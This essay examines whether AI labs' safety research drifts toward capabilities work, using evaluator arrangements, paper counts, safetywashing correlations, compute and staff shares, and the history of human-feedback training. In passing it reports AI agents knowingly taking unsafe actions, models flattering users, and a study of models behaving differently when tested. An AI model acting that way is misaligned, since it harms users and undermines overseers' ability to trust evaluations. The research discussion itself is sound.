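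Cotra doubts that many safety claims are ready for this treatment. Companies seldom make structured claims about risk that outsiders could clearly verify or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may mean only that training taught the model to do well on it. Her argument suggests that embedded evaluators can still be useful, but will spend much of their time helping to work out what would count as evidence.

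### Why evaluators do not set the research agenda

Evaluators have some freedom under these agreements. At OpenAI, METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is assessing and revise its searches and experiments as it learns more. This is operational autonomy, as defined earlier. OpenAI still decides which run METR studies. Transluce needs OpenAI's permission for any access beyond the original agreement, but it will publish which requests OpenAI refused.

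None of these evaluators can assign a lab's researchers to a new question or give them chips. They could recommend a project, as Goodfire will do more or less directly, since OpenAI's researchers are its main audience. Mowshowitz thinks this makes Goodfire's role look a lot like contract work. He has a point, but contract work may still be worthwhile if it makes a model easier to understand.

There is also a good reason to keep outside evaluators from setting a lab's research agenda. If METR told Anthropic which safety problems to study, it would later have to judge its own advice. A lab's managers might also stop looking for dangers that METR had not mentioned. The drawback is that an evaluator may find every test honest and still have no say when nobody is studying the most worrying problem.

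Evaluators could at least report that kind of gap. METR has already used staffing and compute data to study how quickly Anthropic's research is speeding up. If Anthropic allowed it, METR could use the same data to estimate how much staff and compute go to safety, and whether they are shifting toward product work.

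## Measurements of what labs' safety research produces and whether it serves capabilities

METR can use Anthropic's staffing and compute data because Anthropic gives it internal access. Anyone else studying whether a lab's safety research is shifting toward capabilities work has to rely on what the lab releases, which is mostly papers and test scores, with an occasional figure on compute.

### Counting papers by topic

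The simplest method is to count a lab's safety papers and see which topics they cover. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, collected 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted the papers by approach and considered whether each approach would also help a company commercially. These were the five largest groups, with two tied for fifth place:

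| Approach | Papers | Would it make products more useful? |
|---|---|---|
| Better training on human feedback | 31 | Yes, models become much more helpful |
| Interpretability | 19 | Indirectly, since models become easier to improve |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Yes, for high-stakes uses, sometimes at a cost in peak performance |
| Tests for dangerous properties | 9 | Possibly, through lessons about improving models |
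| Reducing power-seeking | 3 | Some methods could make models less useful |

Nearly 40 percent of the papers were about the approach with the clearest commercial benefit. Only one was about model organisms, models that researchers train to deceive or misbehave in order to study that behavior. None was about controlling a model that might be working against its developers.

Drift would produce this pattern, but so would a sincere effort to fix the most obvious faults of early chatbots. The largest group also includes both methods that companies already used and speculative ones such as debate, in which two AI systems criticise each other's arguments before a human judge. A shift from debate to refining chatbots would therefore not change the count.

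A more recent and much larger count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences since 2019. Safety's share rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026, with one of the three conferences still to come that year. Most of this growth came from outside the labs and the organisations that specialise in safety. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a lab, safety group or funder on the study's list, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026.

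Google DeepMind's researchers appear on 107 of the safety papers but led only 42, so a lab's measured contribution depends on whether one counts every paper its researchers worked on or only those they led. Papers on model organisms and control are still rare, at 14 of 2,328 combined. This doesn't show that labs neglect these topics, because the count covers only conference papers, and much safety research appears in blog posts and preprints.

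*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared research at five AI companies and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. Safety and reliability made up 16 percent of the companies' papers on generative AI and 12 percent of the universities'. But only 4 percent of the companies' papers dealt with high-risk uses and harms such as medical advice, misinformation and persuasion. A keyword search for work on persuasion, addiction, flattery and similar behaviour found six company papers.

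This could be a different kind of drift, away from questions whose answers might hurt sales. Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a belief among safety researchers that catastrophic risks matter most. A count can't distinguish between these causes, since a researcher who thinks AI might escape human control has a reason other than sales to leave the study of addictive chatbots to others.

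A count of safety papers would also rise if researchers started calling their fairness work "safety", even if the research itself hadn't changed. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which covers 69,290 papers at ten conferences, therefore counts safety and ethics research separately and records whether researchers use the vocabulary of safety or of ethics to describe harm to people.

Counting citations instead of papers gives more weight to influential work, but a single error can then distort the result. Strauss and colleagues recorded 17,709 citations for OpenAI's work, but their data omit the roughly 13,000 citations of its best-known paper on human feedback. Including them would have raised the company's total by almost three-quarters.

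### How unpublished work distorts the counts

Labs publish some kinds of research more readily than others, so the trend in their publications can be the opposite of the trend in their research. Suppose, with invented numbers, a lab publishes half of its safety projects in each of two years, but only a fifth of its capabilities projects in the first year and a twentieth in the second. Safety's share of the lab's publications could then rise even if its share of the lab's projects fell.

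| | Safety projects | Capabilities projects | True safety share | Papers published (safety + capabilities) | Safety share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 50 + 20 | 71% |
| Year 2 | 60 | 140 | 30% | 30 + 7 | 81% |

Safety research has shrunk by 40 percent, yet an outsider who counts papers would conclude that the lab is becoming more committed to safety.

Finke's *How much of AI labs research is safety* classified 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind by their titles. In this count, safety's share was rising at OpenAI and falling steadily at Anthropic, which surprised Finke, given the two companies' reputations. Readers soon pointed out that the count left out Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where many of its safety results appear. One commenter added that labs publish little of their work on improving language models,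 while Google DeepMind publishes a lot of unrelated science, which makes its safety share look smaller.

Labs also choose which safety results to publish. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to keep some robustness research private for a good reason, which is that it could help attackers. Google DeepMind has also allegedly blocked papers because they were unflattering, which would be a bad reason, and outsiders can't tell which reason explains a missing paper. Strauss and colleagues found signs that public AI research fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. An embedded evaluator could correct for much of this selection by counting finished projects, including unpublished ones, and reporting the totals without revealing the findings.

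### Testing whether a safety score measures general ability

Test scores can help show what safety research achieves. If a lab announces that its new model is more truthful, the improvement might come from safety research or simply from the model being bigger and knowing more. Ren, Basart and colleagues devised a check for this in *Safetywashing* (2024). They use the term to mean presenting capability gains as safety gains.

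The calculation is easiest to follow with five invented models:

| Model | Knowledge test | Maths test | Capabilities score | Truthfulness test | Resistance to flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | −2.1 | 30 | 80 |
| B | 50 | 40 | −0.5 | 35 | 60 |
| C | 60 | 35 | −0.3 | 50 | 70 |
| D | 70 | 45 | 0.8 | 45 | 40 |
| E | 80 | 60 | 2.1 | 70 | 50 |

Subtracting each test's average and dividing by its standard deviation puts the two ability tests on the same scale. Model A's 40 on the knowledge test becomes −1.41 and its 20 on the maths test becomes −1.53. The next step is to find the first principal component, the weighted combination of tests along which the models differ most. With two positively related tests, this is the sum of the rescaled scores divided by √2, so model A's capabilities score is −2.1. With the 12 tests that Ren and colleagues used, a computer finds how much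 weight each test gets.

The last step is to compare the models' ranking on capabilities with their ranking on a safety test. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, the rank correlation is

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / *n*(*n*² − 1).

The truthfulness test ranks these models in the same order as the ability tests, except that C and D swap places, so Σ*d*² is 2 and the correlation is 0.9. On resistance to flattery, Σ*d*² is 36 and the correlation is −0.8, so the more capable models tend to flatter more.

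Ren and colleagues did this for 26 real chat models. They scored every safety test so that higher was safer.

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 0.79 |
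| Calibration error | States confidence that matches its accuracy | 0.20 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to bypass its safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety tests they examined were strongly correlated with capabilities. Capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other, so TruthfulQA, one of the safety tests, was more strongly correlated with general ability than many capability tests are with one another. Ren and colleagues counted any correlation below 0.40 as low, but with only 26 models, a measured correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.7, so tests near that threshold could belong on either side.

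The check is useful for detecting drift because it needs no access to a lab. If a lab's advertised safety results come increasingly from the top half of the table, its "safety progress" may be a by-product of larger models. Ren and colleagues cite Google DeepMind, which reported its models' scores on an easy version of a social bias test as a safety result. The test's creators had included that version only for comparison, and its correlation with capabilities was 0.77.

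### What a high correlation does not prove

Ren and colleagues suggest that if a test measures a safety property well and its scores correlate closely with capabilities, researchers should probably work on something else, because larger models will fix the problem anyway. That is sensible advice for allocating effort, but a high correlation doesn't show that the problem is unimportant.

A problem can occur at a lower rate and still do more harm if the model is used more. Suppose a model makes a dangerous mistake in 10 percent of 1,000 medical decisions, and its successor makes one in 2 percent of 100,000. The error rate has fallen by four-fifths, but the number of mistakes has risen from 100 to 2,000.

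Researchers use QuALITY to study how people could supervise a model that knows more than they do, but the test may also miss the hard part of that problem. A more capable model answers more of the test's questions correctly, yet its wrong answers don't become easier for a supervisor to spot. Ren and colleagues conclude that such tests fail to isolate a safety property. This doesn't mean that the problem of supervision will be solved without work aimed at it.

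Successful safety research can create a high correlation between safety and capability. If one lab invents a good defence against jailbreaks and all the others build it into their best models, more capable models will start to resist jailbreaks better. Ren and colleagues would count this as a success and a reason to move on to other problems. An outsider who saw only the later correlation could wrongly conclude that the defence had never been safety research.

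A low correlation proves little either, since random scores would also have a correlation near zero. Strong negative correlations need care too. WMDP, which has a correlation of −0.88, tests models on dangerous knowledge and reverses the score, so before the reversal it is as closely tied to general ability as QuALITY. It is hard to use for safetywashing because a lab can't raise the score by making its model generally smarter, though it could raise it by making the model more ignorant.

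If a lab applies a new training method to one model and compares the result with the same model trained in the usual way, extra size can't explain any improvement. Ren and colleagues accept this but doubt that researchers will keep to such comparisons once a score becomes popular, because making the model bigger is an easier way to raise it.

Later work examines the same problem in AI agents. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews 40 tests, several of which suggest that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. Agents also often recognise that an action is unsafe and take it anyway. This fits the gap in Ren and colleagues' results between ETHICS, which tests moral knowledge, and sycophancy, which tests behaviour. Of the 40 tests, 24 measure only safety, so a lab might improve its score on many of them by making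 an agent that refuses every task.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of agent tests, notes that Ren and colleagues did not rerun agents under matched conditions, though doing so would help show what causes differences in scores. It also cites a comparison of 12 models on four agent-safety tests that found poor agreement between the tests. If tests rank models differently, a lab can advertise its score on the test where its model does best.

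*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2, an early model that could barely write a coherent page, because GPT-5 could help someone design a weapon. A newer model can therefore pass more safety tests than its predecessor and still be more dangerous.

### Shares of compute and staff

Resources are harder to relabel than papers, and a change in resources should be visible before the resulting research is. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) reports that safety received 6 percent of research compute in the week of 13 to 20 July. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company warns that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so the share does not measure its total effort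 on safety.

That caveat is fair, but the share could still reveal drift if Anthropic published it regularly with the same definitions. A single week is a poor baseline. If a lab started a large training run that increased its research compute by half, safety's share would fall from 6 to 4 percent even if safety researchers kept all their chips. A constant share of a growing total can also hide that capabilities researchers are gaining far more chips than safety researchers. A lab should therefore report both the share and the amount.

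Comparing companies is harder because Anthropic's figure is a share of research compute, whereas OpenAI's 2023 pledge was a share of the compute it had secured by a certain date. Gan cites a 2024 proposal by Bengio and colleagues that at least a third of AI research budgets should go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6 percent isn't directly comparable to that third, because a budget also includes salaries, which make up much of the cost of research that needs few chips.

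The biggest uncertainty is what counts as safety. Gan points out that a cloud provider can tell whether chips are training a model or running one, but that it is harder to tell safety research from capabilities research. If a lab spent 6 percent of its research compute on dedicated safety projects and another 15 percent on training models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, it could truthfully report 6 percent or 21 percent, depending on its definition. The 21 percent figure would also stay the same if the lab moved compute from the dedicated projects to the training.

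Staff counts have the same problem. Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time people do post-training alignment work across the industry. Counting them all as safety researchers would make the labs' safety staff look several times larger than the dedicated teams, such as Superalignment, which had about 25 members left in 2024. Public staff figures mostly cover single teams and rarely include the proportion of a lab's researchers who work on safety, so they are too weak to show a trend.

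Finke recommends the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, an independent rating of AI companies, as a much better comparison than his own count of posts. A rating can use more kinds of evidence, but chips and staff are still hard to assess because raters can only score what a company discloses or outsiders can observe.

### Asking the researchers

Individual researchers' accounts are informative because researchers know whether managers refused their requests for chips or asked them to soften a conclusion, but these accounts are hard to generalise from. Finke writes that safety researchers he knows at Google DeepMind seem to have more trouble than others getting resources or permission to publish. This fits the press reports about the lab's publication rules, but it is second-hand and he gives no numbers.

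Carlsmith describes subtler pressures in the post that announced his move to Anthropic. He thought working there might change his views and what he felt able to say, and that a high salary or shares in the company might make him less willing to push for anything that hurt it commercially. He planned to arrange his finances so he could afford to leave, and to keep in touch with people who disagreed with his new colleagues. He wrote this before he started, so it is evidence of what a thoughtful recruit worries about, not of what happened to him. A survey that asked researchers only whether they feel free would miss these pressures, since someone whose views had shifted would honestly answer yes.

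In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic cited a staff survey about AI's role in the company's research. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report in May and concluded that the answers provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the small sample and the framing of the questions. Anthropic's summary had also counted a missing answer as a "no". With 20 respondents, one such error changes a result by five percentage points.

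A better survey of safety staff would ask about events instead of feelings. It could ask whether, in the past year, a researcher had dropped a safety project because she expected a refusal, or whether anyone had asked her to remove an unfavourable result. After the October dismissals at OpenAI, staff there may fear that an honest answer could cost them their jobs. One standard technique for sensitive questions protects them with a coin toss. Each person tosses a coin in private, answers "yes" if it lands heads and tells the truth if it lands tails. If the true share of people who would say yes is *p*, the expected share of yes answers is

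½ + ½*p*.

If 60 percent say yes, the estimate of *p* is 20 percent, but nobody can tell which individuals had something to report. This anonymity makes the estimate less precise. With 60 respondents, its standard error would be about 13 percentage points, so it could detect widespread pressure but not a few serious cases.

### How human-feedback training became a product method

The history of training on human feedback shows why these measurements are hard to interpret. Delaney and colleagues describe this training as a method that researchers first developed for safety. People often can't write down exactly what they want a model to do, but they can usually say which of two answers is better.

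In the common version of the method, people compare pairs of answers, and developers use their choices to train a second model that gives each answer a score, *r*. The scores fit the data well if the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is close to

1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*ᴬ − *r*ᴮ)).

An answer that scores one point higher should win about 73 percent of the time. Developers then train the main model to produce high-scoring answers.

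This procedure does not separate safety from usefulness. The model learns to refuse requests for weapon-making instructions if people prefer a polite refusal, and to write better code if they prefer code that works. It can also learn to flatter people if they like hearing that they are right. Before this training, a language model mainly predicted how a text would continue. Afterwards it was much more likely to do what the user asked, which made it far easier to sell. Strauss and colleagues say that this kind of applied alignment research helped make OpenAI's and Anthropic's products prominent.

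The earlier measures would classify this work differently. In a paper count, it is safety research, and the largest topic. By Ren and colleagues' test, it is close to capabilities, since scores on MT-Bench, which measures how well answers match people's preferences, have a 0.79 correlation with capabilities. A staff count could include hundreds of people or leave them all out. The researchers who developed the method may never have changed their goals, so even a candid survey might not have revealed any drift.

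### The argument that lab safety work feeds capabilities

Critics conclude from cases like this that a company's safety research can't be separated from capabilities research. One informal argument against alignment research, listed by Ren and colleagues, is that people prefer smarter assistants, so training a model to satisfy people also makes it more capable. Managers then have a reason to fund the safety methods that improve the product and neglect the rest. One commenter on Finke's post goes further, arguing that the world would be slightly safer if the labs had no safety teams, because it would be easier to persuade governments to shut the companies down.

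The main reply is that a safety method protects nobody until developers use it, and they are more likely to use one that improves their product. Suppose one method halves the harm a model does but makes the product worse, so only one lab in ten adopts it. Another cuts harm by a fifth but improves the product, so nine in ten adopt it. If all the labs would otherwise do equal harm, the first method reduces total harm by 5 percent and the second by 18 percent.

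However, in the same example, the benefit disappears if the second method also makes models so much more capable that each adopter's remaining harm rises by 25 percent, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. The disagreement is therefore largely about the size of this side effect, which nobody has measured for human-feedback training. It also matters whether product teams would soon have invented the method themselves. If they would have invented it six months later, the safety team deserves credit for six months of protection and blame for six months of faster progress.

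Carlsmith defends safety work inside labs differently. He thinks restraining AI development is extremely important, but that much of its value comes from giving researchers time to learn how to make advanced systems safe. Someone has to do that research, and he thinks people inside labs can also help with restraint, for example by sharing credible evidence of danger. His argument counters the claim that safety researchers should all work elsewhere, but it doesn't show that a lab will give them the chips to look for that evidence or let them publish it.

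The critics' argument is strongest for methods that train models to please users, and weaker for work such as Ines's investigation of how a model behaves during testing. Her findings may eventually help someone build a better model, but they could first make the lab's existing safety results less believable. A product team has little reason to do the safety work of finding such flaws.
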